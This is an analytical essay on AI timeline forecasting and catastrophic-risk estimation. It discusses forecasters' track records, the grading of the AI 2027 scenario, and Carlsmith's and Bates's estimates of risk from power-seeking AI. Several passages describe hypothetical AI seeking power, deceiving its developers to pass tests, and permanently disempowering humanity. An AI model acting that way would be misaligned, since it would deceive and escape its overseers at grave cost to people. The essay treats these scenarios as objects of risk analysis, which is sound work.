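Ord's argument has less force for people who have studied the question closely. A commenter on his essay, who gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, says that taking other experts' views into account widens the distribution slightly and moves its median only a little later, while also raising the probability of very early dates. The commenter usually states a forecast close to the one they held before deferring to others, because otherwise experts could adopt one another's opinions and then count the resulting agreement as further evidence.

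A small amount of deference can matter when estimating the chance of a very long wait, even if it barely changes the median. If A gives B's forecast a fifth of the weight, A's median moves from the end of 2030 to early 2033, but the probability of arrival after 2050 rises from 4% to 13%.

Whether to average experts' forecasts depends on how much evidence the experts share. Suppose two people begin with a 50% chance of AI by 2050, and each then finds evidence that raises it to 90%. If they found the same evidence, the combined probability is still 90%. If their evidence is independent, each piece multiplies the odds by nine, so the combined odds are 81 to 1 and the probability is almost 99%. The chance of a later arrival is then about 1% instead of 10%.

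AI forecasters can all make the same mistake because they use much of the same evidence, such as METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's compute data, and read one another's forecasts. If a hundred forecasters each have a typical error of ten years and their errors are independent, the average of their dates has a typical error of one year. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of about seven years, roughly the same as the average of two independent forecasters.

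Ord's argument also requires a way to choose whose opinions count. Publishing at AI conferences takes technical skill, which may not help much with predicting dates decades ahead. Superforecasters have good records on general forecasting questions but usually know less about AI. One way to compare the two groups is by their short-term forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters predicted risks and technological progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

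Both groups were surprised, but the experts had given the outcome 3.7 times as much probability. Assuming that one group's probabilities were right and that this question was the only evidence, a reader who had trusted both groups equally would now have 79% confidence in the experts. That is too much weight for one result from a tournament with 172 questions, though other results point the same way. Hadshar compared the superforecasters' predictions about computing with the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. Some of the superforecasters' predictions were already inaccurate by 2023, even though they were more recent than Cotra's and were for an earlier date.

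Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
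|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | about 3.5 hours (experts and superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

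The panel made its time-horizon forecasts in April and May 2026, when the best result was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of Anthropic's Mythos that nearly reached the figure the panel expected at the end of the year.

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Early gains come from doubling a small number, so a score that has risen from 2% to 4% may next reach 8%, and someone who expects another two percentage points will soon forecast far too low. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

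The largest error concerned research mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had not formally validated the solution when Todd wrote, and validation could take several years. By October, AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium problem by December 2027.

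Researchers' forecasts had not been moving towards this result before it happened. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to need another 27 years, until 2050. Between the two surveys, they moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence five years earlier but their forecast for this milestone about four years later. These opposite movements are another sign that many respondents had no stable picture of how AI would develop, although a researcher can expect machines to match people before machines solve a Millennium problem without contradiction, because people have solved only one of the seven.

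### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is one of the few detailed forecasts that, on most measures, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and by August the AI Futures Project's estimate was 70–90%, according to Todd.

The measures behind that single figure differed widely. Leading systems solved 74.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the scenario. AI's help with research was behind the scenario, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had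 lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, rather than because progress was slow.

The method of averaging matters too. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or, using the median, 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower range. They were grading their own work, so choosing the less flattering result helps their credibility.

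In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since publication in April 2025 gives these dates:

| Pace relative to the scenario | Programming fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the measured pace will continue once AI starts speeding up its own development, a part of the scenario that no grading has yet covered. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, at a 65% pace, slower growth in computing power and staff would push the period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But even the slowest row ends about 13 years before 2042, the latest AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence. A reader who dismissed the scenario as too fast in 2025 would have been further off on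 revenue than the scenario was.

### Predictions that came too soon

AI also has a long history of premature predictions. When researchers proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name, they expected ten people to make "a significant advance" in two months, as Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* recounts. The topics they planned to study included language, creativity and machines that improve themselves.

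A more recent example shows that a prediction about AI's abilities can hold up better than a prediction about their effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In a June 2026 interview, which appears in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he called this "way early" and gave two reasons. Cheaper interpretation led hospitals to perform more scans, so demand for radiologists did not fall. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to people, whereas most radiologists do much more.

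AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions. By 4 September 2026, it had settled five of the eleven, and four of those five were wrong. Besides Hinton's, the wrong predictions were Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct prediction was of the olympiad gold medal that superforecasters had thought so unlikely.

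The ledger tracks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasts. Todd's sample covers 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast, so almost anyone who had extrapolated an older trend would have underestimated progress. A sample from the 1960s or the 2010s might have shown the opposite.

The track record of AGI forecasts is also unavoidably biased. Until people agree that AGI has arrived, the only forecasts that can be marked wrong are those whose dates have passed. Every settled forecast will therefore have been too early, even if most of the others turn out to be too late. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the critic Gary Marcus argued in early 2026 that predictions of imminent AGI had been badly wrong. Such failures count against people who were confident of a particular early date, but not against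 someone who gave that date a 10% chance. In July 2025 Marcus had also called a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but that forecast did well.

### Outcomes outside the stated intervals

One could test whether forecasters' tails are wide enough by counting how often outcomes fall outside their intervals. Outcomes should fall outside an 80% interval one time in five, about equally often above and below it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts for this kind of check.

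Todd's own forecasts offer a very small test. By his count, three were inside his interval and two were outside, both because progress was much faster than he expected. If these were 80% intervals and the five outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least twice 26% of the time, so the count alone doesn't show that his intervals were too narrow. Some forecasts were for dates that had not yet come, including a revenue forecast that might prove too high.

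The direction of the misses is more informative, but less so than it first appears, because both benchmarks reward skill at hard, checkable problems and one improvement in training could have caused both errors. The AI Futures Project had a similar surprise in November 2026, when the speed-up at Anthropic turned out to be something its model had treated as very unlikely. Several forecasts, including one from people already known for predicting early dates, have thus given low probabilities to early outcomes that then occurred.

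Surveys provide another test, because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't expect to revise a probability in a known direction; any revision they expect should be made now. The researchers' 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey. With a constant hazard rate and no new evidence, the wait would have stayed the same length, so the date would have moved to about 2069 in the 2024 survey. It moved to 2042 instead.

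Of the 19 years by which the forecast date moved earlier, 13 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The overall shift looks like that of a group that keeps reacting too slowly, but one large surprise is compatible with good forecasting. Extrapolating the trend would also be reckless. The forecast wait shortened from 45 years to 18 over eight years, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 2030, but opinions may not keep changing at a constant speed.

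Older surveys also show that expert opinion can change little over many years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median of 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence and a 90% chance by 2075, from a poll first published in 2014. The 2026 panel's median for AGI is still 2050, and the panel gives about a one-third chance that AGI will not arrive by 2075. Its stricter definition probably explains some of the lack of change, since AI had improved far more by 2026 than most people had expected.

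### From benchmarks to transformation

Forecasters' underestimates of benchmark progress are a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, but how much sooner depends on what else it requires. Suppose a forecaster expects a twelve-year wait, with five years for skills that benchmarks measure and seven for everything else. If progress on the measured skills turns out to be twice as fast, the wait falls to nine and a half years. It would fall to six if benchmarks measured everything transformative AI requires, but the measurements of everyday work at OpenAI and Google are a reason to think they don't.

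Economic forecasts have been more accurate than benchmark forecasts. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and none had appeared. In November 2026, Hanania argued in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement had been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Forecasters who correctly predicted rapid improvement have not yet earned the same trust for their predictions of disruption.

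In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defines a diffusion gap as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He says that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. AI has spread faster so far.

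Economists and AI experts also disagree about how large the economic effects of capable AI will be. A team led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three paths for AI until 2030. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that only people in the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year even on the fastest path. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance of growth above 15% a year by 2100, compared with 19% for experts. Both groups may be underestimating the economic effects, as they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but no outcome so far shows that they are.

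AI could reach Ord's threshold for transformative AI before any of these effects appear. An AI company can use its systems for research without waiting for banks or hospitals to reorganise, and AI that doubled the rate of scientific progress might do so before it replaced many workers. Weak economic effects in 2026 are therefore stronger evidence against rapid automation of ordinary jobs than against an early date for transformative AI.

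Forecasters have also estimated the chance of such a research-driven acceleration directly. In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that two years in the near future would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024 (METR, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the medians as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They still thought it unlikely that progress would become three times as fast, so they expected other limits to remain after AI had passed a demanding test of research ability.

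## How the tails change estimates of catastrophic risk

A timeline distribution becomes an estimate of risk once a forecaster adds how dangerous arrival would be at each date. The total risk is the probability of each arrival date multiplied by the conditional risk for that date, summed over all the dates:

total risk = Σ P(arrival at t) × P(catastrophe | arrival at t)

Catastrophe usually means that AI permanently takes control of the future away from humanity, though definitions vary. "Never" counts as one of the possible arrival dates for transformative AI, and if it never arrives, the risk of catastrophe is zero. In this example, which uses invented numbers, early arrival is the most dangerous.

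| Arrival | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| After 2040, or never | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **13.25%** |

The years before 2030 have less than half of the probability but about two-thirds of the risk. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points of probability from the first row to the last, much as Halstead did when he adjusted his model by hand, the total risk falls by 1.5 points to 11.75%. That drop is the ten points multiplied by the difference between the two rows' conditional risks, 20% and 5%. If the catastrophe were human extinction, it would mean about 120 million fewer expected deaths (the world's population multiplied by the change in probability).

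A tail therefore affects total risk in proportion to how much its conditional risk differs from that of other dates. If every date were equally dangerous, no error about the tails would change the total, as long as AI arrived eventually. If the conditional risks in the first and last rows were swapped, making late arrival more dangerous than early arrival, moving the same ten points would raise the total from 10.25% to 11.75%.

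The last row also combines arrival after 2040 with no arrival at all. If ten of its 25 points are for "never", the conditional risk for arrival after 2040 must be 8.3%, not much lower than in the 2030s, for the row to average 5%. Moving ten points from before 2030 to "never" then reduces total risk by 2 points, while moving them to arrival after 2040 reduces it by only about 1.2. A forecaster who makes the late tail longer therefore needs to decide how much of it is "never".

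Even a thin tail of the arrival forecast can account for most of the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, and the risk of catastrophe is 50% if it does and 5% if it arrives later. The total risk is then 9.5%, and more than half of it comes from the early tail. If the risk given early arrival were 10% instead, the same tail would account for less than a fifth of the total.

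Forecasters know even less about the conditional risks than about the dates. In the original example, if the conditional risk before 2030 could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the total could range from 6.5% to about 27%. That range is more than ten times as large as the change from moving ten percentage points of probability between the tails.

### Whether a later arrival would be safer

Later arrival may be safer, mainly because people would have more time to prepare. Researchers could make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Governments could pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties.

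Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable method of alignment, and the conditional risk is 25% without one and 3% with one. The conditional risk is then 23% if AI arrives after two years, 18% after eight and 11% after twenty. It falls slowly because researchers might still not have found a method after twenty years.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) observes that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. He also expects minor failures to act as warnings before a major one, but society has less time to learn from them and correct them if AI's abilities grow quickly. Ord, in his Forethought essay, would bet that if transformative AI arrives within two years, events will resemble the story in *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly setting off AI that improves itself.

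However, some of the extra years may not help much. An alignment method that works on today's language models might not work on a system built differently, and Carlsmith notes that the arrival date affects how much researchers can learn about future risks from present systems. Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years ago, and that AI's core technology could change as much in the next nine years. The most useful years for safety research may be the last few, when researchers can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

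Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence, could be faster if AI arrives late. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo says part of him thinks it should then be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently, leaving AI researchers plenty of quick improvements to find.

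The size of this effect depends on why AI was late. If computing power grows by 50% a year, there will be about 130 times as much after twelve years. If researchers spent those years missing a single idea, then once they found it, developers could immediately run 130 times as many copies of the resulting system as they could have twelve years earlier. But if AI was late because it needed 100 times as much computing power as expected, they could run only 1.3 times as many. A delay caused by a shortage of computing power is therefore less likely to end in a sudden acceleration than one caused by a missing idea.

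In the group's own model, by contrast, an earlier superhuman coder tends to be followed by faster acceleration. Considering only improvements in research taste, 17% of its simulations had a very aggressive acceleration, in which each doubling of AI's effect on research took less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the proportion was 35%. Some inputs that make automation more powerful both bring the coder's arrival forward and speed up the progress after it. The group also assumed that rapid improvement in coding tends to go with rapid improvement in research taste, so the result partly follows from that assumption. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this relationship.

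In the alignment example, accumulated computing power would cancel the benefit of the extra research time only if, after twenty years, it raised the conditional risk without a reliable method from 25% to about 58%. A somewhat faster takeoff would reduce that benefit but not remove it.

The politics could change just as much. In Ord's description of 2035, different companies may lead AI after an investment bubble has burst. American export controls may have led China to build a chip industry ahead of its rivals, and China may have invaded Taiwan. People who warned about AI may have less influence over its arrival than they have now, because so many years went by without the transformation they had described. But unemployment might also have reached double figures, which could make the public much keener on regulation. Ord lists these possibilities to argue for flexible plans, without claiming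 that they make late arrival more dangerous overall.

The cause of a delay also affects the politics. An international agreement to slow down would leave inspectors and rules that could help manage AI when it came, whereas a war would leave rival governments less willing to cooperate. The risk of catastrophe given late arrival is an average over all these causes of delay, so it can't show whether deliberately slowing AI down would make it safer. A planned delay might be much safer than the average, or more dangerous if companies used it to stockpile chips.

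Later arrival is probably safer on balance, because research and regulation can reduce the risk directly, while the arguments against this view depend on the delay having particular causes. Those arguments still make it harder to defend the claim that early arrival is much riskier than late arrival.

### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

Published estimates of AI risk often use a deadline instead of summing over dates. Carlsmith, for example, estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Extinction would qualify, but so could survival without any control. He divided the path to such a catastrophe into six premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true.

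| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
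| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

He had doubts about the third premise partly because companies would have legal and commercial reasons to avoid systems they didn't trust, and because he expected ordinary tests to catch many problems unless a system was actively deceiving its developers. On the fifth premise, he thought damage of around a trillion dollars, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, was still very far from disempowering humanity.

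Only the first premise is a timeline forecast, and Carlsmith invites readers to replace it with their own. The probabilities of the other five multiply to 7.9%, the risk if such systems become possible. A reader who accepts those five and raises the first from 65% to 90% gets a total risk of 7.1%.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Expecting these systems sooner can't explain the increase by itself, because even certainty about the first premise would bring the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about what happens once these systems are possible, or about catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, for which he would have added only a percentage point or two in 2021.

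Carlsmith's estimate counts only catastrophes before 2070, so giving more weight to late arrival can lower it without lowering the eventual risk. If a reader moves ten points of probability for AI's arrival from before 2070 to after it, the estimate falls by 0.8 points, even if AI would be just as dangerous in 2080. Carlsmith says a later deadline would raise his figure. Anyone comparing two risk estimates therefore needs to check whether they cover the same period.

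As a check against the multiple-stage fallacy, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. He also estimated the chance that each premise was false, in case phrasing them all in terms of disaster had affected his answers. He doubted that these checks removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

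His uncertainty was much larger than any of these adjustments. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had broader reasons to suspect that this estimate was too high, because detailed visions of the future of this kind usually turn out wrong and he discussed the subject mostly with people who already worried about it.

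### Averages and distributions of risk

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that a single number hides the most important feature of estimates like Carlsmith's. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation that put the risk at about 15% if AGI was built.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. Respondents gave a probability for each step of Carlsmith's argument, adapted to assume that somebody builds AGI and to remove the 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers to estimate the risk that AGI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. It repeated this 5,000 times.

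| Summary of the 5,000 estimates | Risk |
|---|---|
| Simple mean | about 9.6% |
| Median | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting every probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. Bates used a close approximation because the computer couldn't take that root. Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3% and that "means are misleading".

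The estimates bunch at the low end because each is a product of six probabilities, so one low answer is enough to make the whole estimate low. A high estimate requires high answers at every step. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and the fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and even a probability of 100% at the sixth step would not raise it.

This explains the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is lower than the simple mean. When the answers for different steps are independent, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, so picking answers at random doesn't change the simple mean. The fall from 9.6% to 1.6% comes entirely from using a different kind of average.

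Readers of the essay objected that decisions should be based on the simple mean. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and nobody can find out which. Across many such cases, the catastrophe would happen 25% of the time, which matches the simple mean. The geometric mean of odds gives only 9%, and a person who bet at those odds would lose money. The median can be even less accurate. If there is a 60% chance that AI is harmless and a 40% chance that it is certain to cause a catastrophe, the median risk is zero, although the chance of catastrophe is 40%.

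The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining several people's estimates of the same quantity. It gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, such as the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which barely affects a simple mean. Forecasters could reasonably use it to combine opinions about one step of the argument. Once they have a distribution over possible levels of risk, they need the simple mean of that distribution to calculate total risk. Bates replied that both averages were defensible and that the distribution mattered more than either.

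The distribution is useful for deciding what to find out. If the risk is high, it could be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit to reduce it. If it is low, Bates suggests treating it as governments treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response in an emergency. Someone who knows only the mean might choose a policy halfway between these, which would be wrong either way. Bates therefore recommends spending much more on learning whether the risk is high or low. In the survey, one of the most informative questions was whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had already gained some power. Experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and other respondents put it at roughly one in two.

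A stronger objection to the method is that people who give a low probability to one step tend to give low probabilities to the others. Suppose an optimist gives a probability of 10% to each of three steps and a pessimist gives 90%. Their totals are 0.1% and 73%, which average to about 36.5%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average falls to 12.5%, because most of the combinations include at least one of the optimist's low numbers. But no one holds these mixed views, and a single fact about how AI works could make the optimist or the pessimist right about every step.

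The survey shows some of this effect. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead of mixing answers at random, the simple mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates thought the difference was tolerable, given that the answers already differed by a factor of ten or more. But it matters a good deal for the formula, because the random mixing removed almost half of the mean risk.

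Another reader pointed out that the result depends on describing catastrophe as requiring six things to go wrong. One could equally describe safety as requiring several things to go right, such as preventing accidents, theft and misuse. The probability of safety would then be the product of the answers, so a single low answer would make it low. The same random sampling would produce many worlds with a very high risk, even though respondents might hold much the same opinions about AI. Bates tested a four-step version of Carlsmith's argument and still found many low-risk worlds, but that version also required all four things to go wrong.

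### Doubt about a risk estimate

These estimates all depend on models that might be wrong, so the formula Ord and colleagues use to account for flawed models of rare disasters applies here too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk model is badly flawed, and uses a fallback estimate of the risk in that case. The table shows the overall risk for three different fallback estimates.

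| Risk according to the model | With a 1% fallback | With a 10% fallback | With a 30% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 6% | 10% |
| 13.25% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| 90% | 72% | 74% | 78% |

As with timeline probabilities, doubt about the model moves extreme estimates towards the middle. With every fallback, it raises the 0.1% estimate, by a factor of about three to sixty, and lowers the 90% estimate. To keep an estimate as low as 0.1%, a forecaster has to be nearly certain of the model or have other grounds for thinking the risk is tiny.

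Whether unknown unknowns raise or lower an estimate like Carlsmith's 5% depends on the fallback, meaning the probability to use if his model is wrong. His suspicion of detailed visions of the future is a reason to choose a fallback below 5%, but he also recognises routes to catastrophe outside his six premises, which are a reason to choose a higher one. It is hard to choose a fallback objectively because there is no record of how often civilisations survive building AI.

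Forecasters should also doubt their conditional risks more for distant dates, since they know less about the technology and politics of 2050 than of 2028. In the first example, suppose the conditional risk has a 20% chance of being badly wrong for arrival before 2030 and a 50% chance for the last row, and the fallback is 10% in both cases. The early figure falls from 20% to 18%, and the late one rises from 5% to 7.5%. The difference between them shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, so the total should depend less on how likely late arrival is. Moving ten points of probability between the tails now changes the total by about 1 point instead of 1.5.

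### Preparing for early and late arrival

A total risk figure doesn't show when to prepare, because work that would help in 2028 may be useless in 2045. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns that a government minister who hears that experts are unsure may pick whichever date is most convenient, or may wait until the uncertainty goes away, when only hasty responses will be left. He compares the minister to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later.

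Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival instead of insuring against it.

Ord worries that they undervalue projects that take many years to pay off. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. The benefits can also compound. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe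 was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

The essay commenter who defers only slightly to other experts agrees that timelines are uncertain but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival, because the same effort would do more good there. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and it is easier to design a policy or a safety technique for a world much like the present one. The commenter also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. They think work aimed at early arrival would usually remain useful if AI came later, while work aimed at late arrival would help less if AI came early.

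This disagreement depends largely on two numbers. Suppose work aimed at late arrival is worth 1 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. To be equally worthwhile overall, work aimed at early arrival must then have the following value if AI arrives early.

| Chance of early arrival | If early work is worthless when AI is late | If early work keeps a value of 0.5 when AI is late |
|---|---|---|
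| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

With Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, early work has to be four times as valuable as later work to match it, or twice as valuable if half a unit of value carries over. The commenter's 50% chance over the same period is for the full automation of AI research, a different and probably easier milestone. At 50%, even a slight advantage in leverage makes early work the better choice. Two people could therefore choose opposite careers because they disagree only about timelines, or only about whether today's safety techniques will be obsolete by 2040.

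Even if the risk is higher when AI arrives early, work on that scenario may not reduce risk by more, because the risk may be high precisely because there is too little time to do much about it. If the risk were 20% with early arrival and 5% with late arrival, a year of work that removed a tenth of the risk would reduce it by 2 points in the early case and half a point in the late one. But if the same work removed only a fortieth of the early risk, it would reduce it by half a point, the same as in the late case. Another commenter cites this problem as a reason to slow AI down, since alignment research is more likely to succeed if it has more time.

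Planning for early arrival can also do harm. One reader doubted that such work has few drawbacks and gave AI companies as an example. These companies argue that powerful AI could be coming soon, so it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders, and then they push the technology forward. Another reader replied that the advice didn't seem meant for those companies' employees, who in this reader's view have no power to make AI go well.

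The first few people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next hundred, so a community should have some people preparing for each plausible arrival date, even if one date looks most important. Individuals don't each have to hedge. Someone who can influence a law this year can concentrate on that, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years can accept that transformative AI might arrive before the work is finished.

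### Keeping stakes separate from probabilities

Ord notes that people who say AI could transform the world within a few years often mean that this has a decent chance of happening and would matter enormously, even if they don't think it is the most likely outcome. Others say that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's own probability distribution for when transformative AI arrives.

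If a forecaster raises the probability of early arrival because it would be so serious, a funder who also weighs the stakes will count them twice. Suppose early arrival has a 10% chance, and preparing for it is worth three times as much as preparing for a later date. The weights are then 0.3 for early arrival and 0.9 for late, so a funder who divides money in proportion would spend a quarter of it on early arrival. If the forecaster has already allowed for the stakes and reports a probability of 25%, the funder, who has no way of knowing this, will multiply by three again and spend half.

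Readers who judge the stakes differently also can't use a probability that has been adjusted to reflect them. Someone who thinks late arrival would be more dangerous can put an unadjusted 10% into the formula with a different conditional risk, but can't recover that 10% from a figure that mixes it with someone else's values.

Forecasts that exaggerate the chance of early arrival also fail more often. Ord expects some people to see the *AI 2027* scenario as a failed prediction once 2027 passes, because many news outlets reported it as a firm forecast. Forecasters who exaggerate add to the resulting loss of trust, and they would have less influence over how governments and companies prepare if AI came late.
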